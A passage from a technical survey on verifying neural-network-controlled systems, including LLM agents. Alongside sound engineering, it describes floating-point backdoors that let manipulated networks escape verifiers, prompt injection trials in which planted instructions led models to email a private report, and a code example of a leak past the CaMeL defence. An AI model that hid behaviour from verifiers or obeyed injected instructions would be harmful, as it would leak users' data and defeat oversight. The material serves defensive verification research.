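A state-dependent version calculates a separate bound for each region of states. The bound might be 0.2 metres in the middle of the road and 0.9 metres at the edge, and a single bound for all images would not show this difference. The result has the same form as the function M(x), but holds with a specified probability. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on such bounds as a way to put measured uncertainty into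 the contract between perception and the rest of the system. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) presents an earlier method, which learns from data a set that contains the true value with high probability, and applies it to the vision software of a quadcopter. Separate bounds need more data, because a 99% conformal bound requires at least 99 labelled images per region, or 3,960 for 40 regions.

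### ScenicProver

Sampling can also supply just one part of a larger argument. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool in which every contract has a probability p and a confidence c. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof in the theorem prover Lean, which gives p = 1, or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then combines contracts by fixed rules:

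| Situation | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both contracts have to hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁c₂ |
| The second contract follows logically from the first | p₁ | c₁ |
| One contract covers a share w of the scenes, the other covers the rest | wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ | c₁c₂ |

The first rule allows for the worst case, in which the two contracts never fail in the same run. If each fails in 1% of runs, at least one may fail in as many as 2%.

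The first case study is an automatic braking system that has to keep more than 5 metres from the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no such guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading is. A proof therefore covers these scenes, which are 35% of the total, and the tool simulates only the other 65%.

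In the second case study, a drone has to fly along a wall in wind without getting too close to it or to the ground. There, assumptions about the sensors and motors, together with proofs, cover 53% of the scenes. The table shows the results after eight hours of simulation, with bounds at 99.9% confidence:

| | Scenes simulated | Scenes counted | Failures | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, distance estimate, tests only | 3,594 | 3,594 | 220 | 92.55% |
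| Braking, distance estimate, tests and guarantees | 3,643 | 5,519 | 197 | 95.59% |
| Drone, tests only | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, tests and guarantees | 1,738 | 3,718 | 0 | 99.81% |

The two drone runs simulated almost the same number of scenes. The second bound is better because ScenicProver also counted as passes 1,980 scenes that it didn't simulate because the proof already covered them. The formula for n passes reproduces both drone figures.

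For the complete braking system, Vin and colleagues report a bound of 94.59% with their method, compared with 91.55% for testing the system as a whole. They add that 15 minutes with their method give a stronger result than eight hours without it. However, both figures assume that the brakes work as specified with a probability of 99% (95.59 + 99 − 100 and 92.55 + 99 − 100), so the 91.55% doesn't come purely from testing the whole system. Only the drone study compares the method with a pure test of the whole system. More simulation would not raise the braking system's bound much, because the distance estimate actually fails in about 3.6% of the counted scenes, so the final bound can't rise much above 95.4%.

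Neither study ran an image network. The simulated camera adds a little random noise to the true distance, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The case studies therefore test the rules for combining evidence, but not whether those rules give useful bounds for real perception. The bounds also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

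### When evidence is not independent

ScenicProver multiplies confidences, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two results at 99% confidence then combine to 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%. Without independence, the chances of error, at most 1% each, might add up, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 98%. The difference is negligible for two results but grows as more are combined. For 50 results at 99%, the combined confidence is 60.5% if they are independent but might be only 50% otherwise.

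Vin and colleagues note that a single simulated run can provide evidence for several contracts at once. This saves time, but the evidence for different contracts is then no longer independent, because an unlucky sample affects all the contracts, so the lower figure is the right one to use.

Much more depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose three sensors each give a bad reading 1% of the time, and the median is bad only if at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, this happens about 0.03% of the time. If they tend to coincide, for instance when fog affects both the laser and the camera, it can happen up to 1.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. ScenicProver's rule for combining probabilities doesn't assume independent failures, but a simulation can still treat them as independent. In the braking study, rain affects the laser but not the camera, so the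 tests would not reveal a failure that rain causes in both.

### From one frame to a whole drive

A camera network makes many estimates per second, and we can infer little about a whole drive from a bound for one frame. If the error rate is 1% per frame, the union bound, which adds up the risks, limits the chance of at least one error in 1,000 frames to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The real chance depends on how the errors cluster, and ranges from 1% if they all occur in the same 1% of drives to 99.996% if they are independent.

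By this calculation, keeping the total risk over 1,000 frames to 1% requires an error rate of at most 0.001% per frame. Showing that at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 independent test images with no errors. At 20 frames per second, 1,000 frames last only 50 seconds, and the same guarantee for an hour would take about 33 million images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran into this problem with TaxiNet. They measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and calculated how likely it is to violate the weakest assumption, which already permits harmless errors. For both versions they tried, the probability tended towards 1 as the taxiing time increased, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

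One remedy is to sample whole runs instead of individual frames. ScenicProver's contracts cover an entire simulated run, so the drone's bound of 99.81% is for a whole flight. The bound on the risk still grows with the number of flights, and the union bound for 100 flights is 19%.

Another remedy is to design the program so that a single error does no harm. The drone combines its two new readings with the previous result, so one bad reading has little effect. If an accident required two wrong frames in a row and errors were independent, the union bound for 1,000 frames would fall from 10 to about 0.1. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because consecutive images are nearly identical, and a network that gets one wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too.

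### When the network's actions determine its inputs

A network's error rate depends on the distribution of images it is measured on. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a rate measured mostly by day wouldn't hold at night. In a closed loop, the distribution can change even if the weather and the road stay the same, because each estimate affects where the next image is taken.

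Suppose a network makes errors on 1% of images from the middle of the lane and on 90% of images from the edge, perhaps because its training data contained few edge images. The team tests it on recordings of a careful human driver, who is at the edge in one frame out of 1,000, and measures an error rate of about 1.1%. When the network drives, each error in the middle moves the car to the edge, and the car returns only when the network gets an edge frame right, which happens 10% of the time. In the long run, the car spends one eleventh of its time at the edge, and the error rate is 9.1%. The network and the road are the same as before, and the team's measurement was correct for the images it used.

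Testing in closed loop avoids this error. Astorga and colleagues learned their contracts from uniformly sampled positions but evaluated them on drives in which the network's own estimates steered the vehicle. ScenicProver's simulations also run the whole loop. In its theory, the distribution of runs depends on both the system and the environment, and the rules for combining contracts require their probabilities to refer to the same distribution.

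This limits how far a team can reuse its results. Vin and colleagues claim that their approach requires new tests only for the components that change. But if a team replaces the controller, the car may spend more time at the edge of the lane, and the old probability for the perception contract may no longer hold even though the network is the same. A contract proved for all inputs doesn't have this weakness.

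State-dependent bounds are less exposed to it than a single average. If the team knows the error rates for the middle and the edge separately, those rates stay valid when the car visits each region more or less often, and the team can calculate the new overall rate. The images within each region still have to resemble the test images, and the loop can prevent that too. A shadow on the road that causes a wrong estimate is probably still in view in the next frame, so the images that follow an error aren't a random sample of the images from that part of the road.

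## From the verified model to the running code

Simulation tests of a camera network run code much like the code that will run in the car, but a network verifier doesn't run that code. It usually reads the network from an exported file and treats it as a function on real numbers, while the car's computer rounds after almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap, and they point out that most publications on network verification rely on the unstated assumption that a guarantee about the file extends to the original program.

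### Rounding depends on the order of operations

Most networks run in single precision, or float32, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 fits exactly, but near 100,000,000 only every eighth one does. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, because the result rounds back down:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

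With real numbers, both lines give 1. But floating-point addition is not associative, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. A single neuron may add thousands of terms, and the mathematical definition of a network doesn't specify their order.

Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious. The activation function SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in float32. At x = 15 the function returns 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. Adding 1 takes the denominator just past 16, where float32 numbers are twice as far apart as just below 16. The denominator rounds up, which makes the fraction smaller.

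### What the exported file leaves open

The file is normally in ONNX, the format that VNN-LIB queries refer to. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, so it may introduce errors. No tool translates the file back into the original program for comparison.

Even a perfect conversion would leave the computation partly undefined, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence, as little more than an operator that takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". It refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for details of this and other operators. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but according to Roy and colleagues, it had announced no release date as of 2026.

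The file also doesn't determine how a particular machine will carry out the computation:

- A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary.
- Software can compute a convolution with a plain loop, a matrix multiplication, Winograd's method or a Fourier transform. Some systems choose automatically, and the choice can change from run to run.
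- To save time or memory, the software may fuse neighbouring layers into a single operation.
- Mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on other platforms, and a 6% difference between complete image-recognition pipelines. Neither figure isolates the effect of rounding in a finished network, because the first includes training and the second includes camera noise. Better evidence of that effect comes from deliberate attempts to break finished proofs.

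### Counterexamples to finished proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and ran them with five different implementations of convolution in PyTorch. Their search for a false proof has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small changes leave its label the same. Changing the brightness by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
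2. Among the permitted changes to that image, find one that brings the network as close as possible to a different label.
3. Adjust the pixels at random, by about a ten-millionth each, until rounding errors tip the network over to the other label.

They searched separately for each implementation, because the implementations round differently, and found such images for all of them. The images show that the verifier's proofs can be false. But they lie at the very edge of what it could prove, so they don't show that an ordinary input is likely to expose the error.

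MIPVerify also rounds in its own calculations. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited this by building networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the verifier missed because of its numerical errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) then showed that a verifier without numerical errors can still be wrong about the running network. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every result the deployed network could produce.

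Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. The exact sum is 512, and float32 arithmetic gives 512 when the terms are added in this order. If 2²⁴ is added first, then the ones, then −2²⁴, the result is 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. A verifier that reports 512 is right about the mathematical network, but the running network may return 0.

Szász and colleagues built neurons like this into a digit classifier as detectors. A detector's output switches the network between normal and malicious behaviour. The table shows the accuracy of one such network in eight environments, with the same weights in each.

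| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Testing this network on a GPU in batches of ten images would reveal no errors, but almost every answer would be wrong if the car then gave it one image at a time.

The researchers ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten caught the backdoor in the table, because their bounds happened to include the detector's other possible outputs. Four caught a second backdoor, which was active in only one of the eight environments. None caught the third, which uses the sum of 512 ones, but it was not active in any environment. Most worryingly, every verifier missed a simpler detector that worked as designed. It computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to distinguish 32-bit from 64-bit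 arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues also prove that interval analysis bounds the running network's output if the analysis uses the same order of operations and number format as the network. This guarantee doesn't hold when the order is unknown, and they suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

### Ordinary networks and manipulated ones

All these backdoors require an attacker who chooses the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compares ordinary networks with manipulated ones. The paper uses a certifier that computes in exact fractions and that its developers had formally verified, so any false result must come from rounding in the network.

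The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. Let m be the amount by which the winning label's score exceeds another label's. If the input moves by at most ε, m can fall by at most Lε, so the winning label cannot change as long as m > Lε for every other label.

On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes people usually verify, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search of the test images found none.

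Murray then added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the small numbers lose precision when added to such large ones, and the rounding error grows about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the label. The same manipulation of a classifier for small photographs led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

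So rounding seems to be a small practical risk when a team has trained the network itself in the usual way, but a serious one when the network comes from an untrusted source. A verifier that reasons only about real numbers can't distinguish these two cases.

### Leaving room for rounding

One repair is to prove a slightly stronger contract. If the running network's output always lies within δ of the exact output, then proving the contract for the exact output with a margin of δ ensures that the running network meets the original contract.

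Adding a constant bias and n − 1 products of weights and inputs gives a rounding error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the absolute values of the n terms, whatever the order of addition. An ideal controller for the cross-wind car computes 4 − 16a + 8b. The absolute values of its three terms add up to at most 25.75, so the error is below 0.000005 metres. Rounding in e adds less than 0.000001 metres. Therefore, if the verifier proves |c + 2x − y| < 1.2499, the running controller meets the original limit of 1.25. In a network with several layers, each layer passes on earlier errors and adds its own, so the allowance for rounding has to be larger.

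For the neuron with 512 ones, the same calculation gives an error bound of more than 1,000, because the terms have a total size of about 2²⁵. The bound correctly allows for an output of either 512 or 0.

Murray uses this idea to repair the Lipschitz check. The new condition is

m > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where m is now the value that the running network produces, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on m at the given input, and E₂ does the same for every input within ε of it. Two allowances are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The argument has to move from the running network to the exact one, then to the nearby input, and finally back to the running network. The running network has no Lipschitz constant of its own, since rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

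The cost is that fewer inputs pass. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified on six networks:

| Test set | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
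| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and replaced part of the worst-case bound with the measured difference. This can be done before deployment and recovers much of the loss.

Rounding affects the photographs most because the rounding bound grows with the size of the whole input, whereas Lε depends only on the size of the permitted change. The input is about 207 times as large as the permitted change for the photographs, compared with 35 times for the characters. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class network has the same architecture.

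The repaired check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the manipulated networks. It takes a few milliseconds per input. But it certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which is a problem because specialised hardware increasingly favours short formats. It also covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU.

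The theorem prover Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray developed both with generative AI. The use of AI matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and people have to review only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. For the Python code, users have to rely on tests and an audit. The checked theory also does not cover some settings. For example, TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software.

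### Networks that don't round

No allowance for rounding is necessary if nothing rounds. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for this. Suppose every term in a neuron's sum is a whole multiple of some power of two within float32's range, such as 1/8,192. If the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 2²⁴ of these units, float32 represents every partial sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. If all the neurons pass this test on all permitted inputs, the running network equals the exact one.

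The ideal car controller passes if the sensor reports positions in steps of 1/1,024 metre. The inputs a and b are then multiples of 1/8,192, and the terms of 4 − 16a + 8b add up to at most 210,944 of these units, far below the limit of about 16.8 million.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 small networks on every input in a stated range, using this test for most of them and an error margin for the rest. One network computes the checksum on payment-card numbers, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ possible inputs. But these networks were not trained; a language model wrote their weights from a description of the task, and most of the weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Trained weights usually fill all 24 digits, so few trained networks would pass the test.

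Both this test and the error margin fail under some settings that people use for speed, such as 16-bit arithmetic, GPU matrix units with reduced precision, and convolution by Winograd's method or Fourier transforms.

### Verifying the network's C code

Another approach is to verify the code instead of an idealised network. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c convert a network into plain C, which specifies the number format and every operation. Software verifiers such as ESBMC and CBMC can then analyse the program with bit-level precision. In principle, they could verify s, e, u and f together, without a separate contract for the network.

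In practice, software verifiers can't yet handle whole networks reliably. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) collected 607 properties of 32 networks written in C for *NeuroCodeBench* and found that the leading verifiers struggled to give correct answers. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has 912 programs, about half of them safe, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

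For most of these programs, Manino and colleagues know the right answer without relying on a verifier. For functions of one variable, they tried every possible float32 input. They built other problems so that the answer follows from the construction, for example by turning a logical formula with a known solution into a network. For the safe problems taken from VNN-COMP, they had to trust the network verifiers, which reason about real numbers.

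Eight software verifiers each had up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. About one in five of the answers they gave was therefore wrong, although these tools are meant to provide certainty. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs call functions such as tanh, which the tools don't fully support, but supplying the source code for those functions made little difference.

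These results come mainly from the 2024 versions of the tools. Most tools improved greatly in the year after the first benchmark appeared, and moderately after the second. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of the main software-verification competition since 2026, which gives developers a reason to keep working on the problem.

Converting a network to C can also invalidate a counterexample. Manino and colleagues translated 208 problems for which network verifiers had found counterexamples. For two of them, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version.

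### Networks that compute with integers

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as every intermediate result fits. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the problem by quantising the network, which means replacing its floating-point numbers with integers, usually 8-bit ones. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 100,000 such products. The designer must still specify how to scale and round the sum for the next layer, but every machine can follow the same rule exactly.

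Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks as one solution. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible way to achieve practical soundness.

Quantisation changes the function a network computes, so it can reduce accuracy, and a proof about the original network doesn't automatically carry over to the quantised one. Mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are designed for real numbers, so verifying the integer version generally requires other methods. Researchers have used integer linear programming and solvers that work on individual bits. For some networks whose weights can take only two values, they can translate the whole question into a logical formula.

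### Checking the verifier's answer

All these methods except brute-force testing also depend on the verifier being correct. Mature verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and Komendantskaya considers it nearly infeasible to verify one directly (*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, 2025). Instead, the verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

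Take the earlier proof that the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, which splits the inputs at zero. A certificate for it has to rule out an output of y ≥ 1.5 in each case:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Combining y ≥ 1.5 with x ≤ 1 gives y − x ≥ 0.5, but y − x is 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. Combining y ≥ 1.5 with x ≥ −1 gives y + x ≥ 0.5, but y + x is 0.

The certificate records the split and, for each case, which conditions to combine and what to multiply each one by. Without searching, the checker confirms that the cases cover everything and that each combination leads to a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear conditions has no solution. Since a ReLU network is linear within each fully split case, this is enough for a complete proof, though the certificate can be long if the verifier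 considered many cases.

Marabou can produce certificates of this kind. Its first checker was an unverified C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so a rounding error could in theory make it accept a false proof. Researchers then wrote another checker in Imandra, a theorem prover in which the same code can be run and proved correct. They proved this checker correct, and it uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors but limits its speed. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

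Another solution is to use a verification method simple enough that the tool itself can be verified, as with the Lipschitz certifier. Exact arithmetic was slow there too, taking tens of hours to compute the constants for the photograph classifier. Murray's version, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, takes 19.5 seconds and gives almost identical values. The simple method is also less precise. For about a fifth of the test photographs, it could not certify the image even with exact arithmetic, and attacks found no counterexample either.

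The checker confirms a certificate's statement about the network in exact arithmetic, so the statement may not hold for the running code. Murray's 24 false certificates came from a verified tool that made no rounding errors. A guarantee for the running code needs a trustworthy proof and either a valid allowance for rounding or a network that doesn't round.

Komendantskaya proposes combining these pieces as "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code". The name refers to proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which programs come with proofs of their own correctness. Here, one programming environment would contain the program s, the conversions e and u, and the proofs that link the network contract to the system property. The environment would call specialised verifiers for the network and check their certificates.

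So far, only a few parts of this research programme work. Vehicle already connects the specification to Marabou and to theorem provers, and the Imandra checker can confirm Marabou's proofs, but Komendantskaya lists building such a checker into a language like Vehicle as a next step. Other verifiers would also need to produce certificates. Checking certificates from newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees would be harder, because it would require a theorem prover with a large library of probability theory.

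## Enforcing the contract while the system runs

A proof about a network needs a contract that a verifier can check and a network small enough for the verifier to finish. When either is missing, conventional code can check each output as the system runs and replace any that breaks the contract. Engineers call this code a shield or runtime monitor. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that a shield intervenes before the unsafe action happens and works the same way regardless of how the controller was trained.

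### A check for the cross-wind car

For the car, the check takes two extra lines:

```
c = u(f(e(reading, previous)))
if not abs(c + 2*reading - previous) < 1.25:
    c = previous - 2*reading
velocity = velocity + c
```

Let x be the current reading, y the previous one, and c the correction. After the `if`, the contract holds whatever the network returned, because either |c + 2x − y| was already below 1.25 or the program has set c to y − 2x, which makes c + 2x − y equal to 0. For example, if the readings are 1 and then 2, the program replaces a correction of 0 with −3.

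The program analyser can now treat the call to the network as havoc. Havoc alone was too weak for a proof, but only corrections that meet the contract now get through. The earlier induction therefore shows that the car stays on the road with any network, even one an attacker has tampered with. The network may also give different answers to the same readings, because the induction uses the contract separately at each call.

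The check also removes most of the implementation gap. It tests the number that the running code produced, so the order of additions and the conversion to ONNX no longer matter. The check's own few operations still introduce rounding errors, but a slightly lower limit, such as 1.2499, allows for them. A faulty network may also return NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number is false, so the check above replaces NaN, but one that began `if abs(...) >= 1.25` would let it through.

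A car that always used y − 2x would stay on the road without a network. The network is useful only if it improves something else, such as the smoothness of the ride, and the contract allows it a range of corrections 2.5 metres wide in which to do so. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in which a verified safe controller can take over from a learned one that performs better.

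### What the check depends on

The check must never allow an action that would leave the system without a safe replacement at a later step. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The train may always brake, but, like the car at the stop sign, it may accelerate only if it can do so until the next decision and still stop in time. At 20 metres per second, with acceleration and braking rates of 1 metre per second squared and one second between decisions, the train needs 241 metres. A check that covered only the next second would let the train accelerate when it is 30 metres from the stopping point, although braking takes 200 metres. Once someone has proved a rule like the train's safe, ModelPlex can turn it into the code of the check.

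Some systems have no fallback like braking; an aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the lack of an obvious fallback as a reason to prove the network's contract in advance. The equipment must also be able to carry out the replacement action. If the car's steering could change its velocity by at most 5 metres per step, it could not make the correction of −7 required after readings of −1 and then 3, and no correction within that limit would meet the contract. Racetrack's lookahead is a weaker check, because it reverses the acceleration without checking whether the reversed move is safe.

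The check also has to finish before the command is due. The car's check takes a few arithmetic operations, but some shields analyse an action's possible consequences while the system runs. Feng and colleagues say that these shields mostly give guarantees for a limited period and have to give up precision for speed, so their own method proves safety beforehand. The network's output may also be late, in which case the program must use the replacement instead of waiting.

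Finally, the check needs correct sensor readings. Suppose the car is at rest in the middle of the road with no wind. The previous reading was correctly 0, but the sensor now reads −2. The network returns 0, which happens to be the best possible correction. The check computes |0 − 4 − 0| = 4, rejects the correction and uses 0 + 4 = 4 instead. One step later the car is off the road, 4 metres from the centre, although the network's correction would have kept it in the middle.

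The proof about the car allows for sensor errors of up to 0.25 metres, so a check built on it is reliable only if the errors stay within that limit. If a camera network supplies the position, the limit has to come from something like the perception error bounds discussed earlier.

Feng and colleagues let the shield learn while it runs. In one of their examples, the train's real acceleration differs from the commanded one in a way that is unknown in advance. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as measurements arrive. If the bounds guarantee a braking rate of only 0.7 m/s², the train needs 286 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Once the measurements support a rate of 0.9 m/s², it needs 222 metres, so the shield can let it run faster for longer. But the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on an assumption about the distribution of the measurement noise.

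### What a shield costs

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tested a shield on control tasks with obstacles, using 200 runs per setting. In one setting, the shielded controller succeeded in 97% of runs and earned an average reward of 51.30. The paper's method, which repairs the system's safety certificate once for each new obstacle, succeeded in every run and earned 54.59. The shield had to intervene again each time the system met the same obstacle, so the shielded runs took 573 seconds of computing in total, compared with 96 for the repaired system. The shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times, depending on the setting.

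These figures come from the developers of the competing method and don't include an unshielded controller, so they don't show how much the shield itself reduced performance. They do suggest that a shield is a poor long-term solution for a network that keeps making the same mistake. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes how to compute the corrections in advance instead and store them for the regions of states where the network is wrong, so that the deployed controller needs neither a safety check nor a separate backup.

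### When the model may return any text

Language models are an obvious case for run-time checks because they are far too large for network verifiers and nobody has a contract that defines a good answer. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send an email or issue a refund. Here, e turns the conversation so far into the model's input, f is the model, and u turns its reply into a tool call. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may return anything, which is the same assumption as havoc.

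Take an agent that handles refunds for one order:

```
refunded = 0
while True:
    call = u(f(e(conversation)))
    if call.tool == "refund" and 0 < call.amount <= total - refunded:
        refunded = refunded + call.amount
        pay(customer, call.amount)
    else:
        refuse(call)
```

(The listing omits the lines that extend the conversation.) The refunds can never add up to more than the price of the order, whatever the model writes. The invariant 0 ≤ refunded ≤ total holds at the start, and the condition in the `if` ensures that every payment preserves it. The program records each amount before paying it, so a payment that seems to have failed can't lead to a second one. The program also supplies `customer` itself, so the model's output doesn't affect who receives the money.

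The safe replacement here is to refuse the call. The program can usually do this because most tools do nothing until it runs them, but refusing can leave a task half finished. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then find that the rules forbid the new booking.

Developers can also constrain the model's output while it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token by probability. With grammar-constrained output, the software sets the probability to zero for every token that could not lead to a valid result. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a kind of shield built into the network. For the refund agent, it would guarantee that a completed reply names an existing tool and contains a number where the amount belongs. The program proof then has to cover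 every well-formed call instead of every possible text, and u can interpret each reply unambiguously. But a fixed grammar doesn't track how much money is left to refund, so the program still needs the `if`. A well-formed call can also be the wrong one, and Chiatti and colleagues point out that reliability also depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, both of which are often brittle.

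The check should be conventional code. Many guardrails instead use a second language model to judge each action, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these judgements have no formal soundness guarantee, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it.

### Limits that hold for any agent

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such rules and a checker written in the theorem prover Lean. In the main example, an agent has to email Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The text must come from a tool that removes the private fields, the address must come from a particular directory, and someone must have approved that exact message. The researchers proved that every email the agent sends meets these conditions and that it never sends more than one, even if the mail tool fails. The proof assumes that the program handles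 one call at a time, that the tool removes the private fields, and that the directory has the right address. The Python code that translates the rules and runs the tools is unverified.

When a policy limits the number of calls, relaxing it can easily block calls it used to allow. Suppose the first permission in a policy allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. The checker uses the first permission that fits, so an agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then delete A again, but not B. Agenra therefore also compares the old policy with the new one and tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old one allowed is still allowed. Its developers tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that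 didn't.

In trials with two language models, Qwen and Hermes, the developers planted instructions to send the raw report. Without a guard, Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 attacks and Hermes in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it, and the developers' hand-written guard worked equally well. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. Trials with newer Claude models showed no security benefit, because none of the attacks succeeded even without a guard.

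These trials also exposed a gap in the policy, which required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the tool that removes private fields. When the developers replayed the recorded calls, the policy allowed five that the hand-written guard rejected. They added the missing rule, which blocks all five. No proof about the checker could have revealed the gap, because the checker was enforcing the policy correctly.

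### Where data may flow

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in an email or web page that an agent reads, and the model may obey it as if it were an instruction from the user. Information-flow control limits the damage by labeling each value by its source, for example as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, and the program refuses a tool call whose inputs carry a forbidden label.

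The labels are easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in CaMeL, one of the leading defences of this kind. In simplified form:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: tmp  = False
if tmp:            rich = False
if rich:           send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

CaMeL would block an email that depended directly on the balance. Here, if the balance is above 1,000, `tmp` becomes false and gets the label "secret". The program then skips the assignment to `rich`, which stays true and unlabeled. The email goes out, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high.

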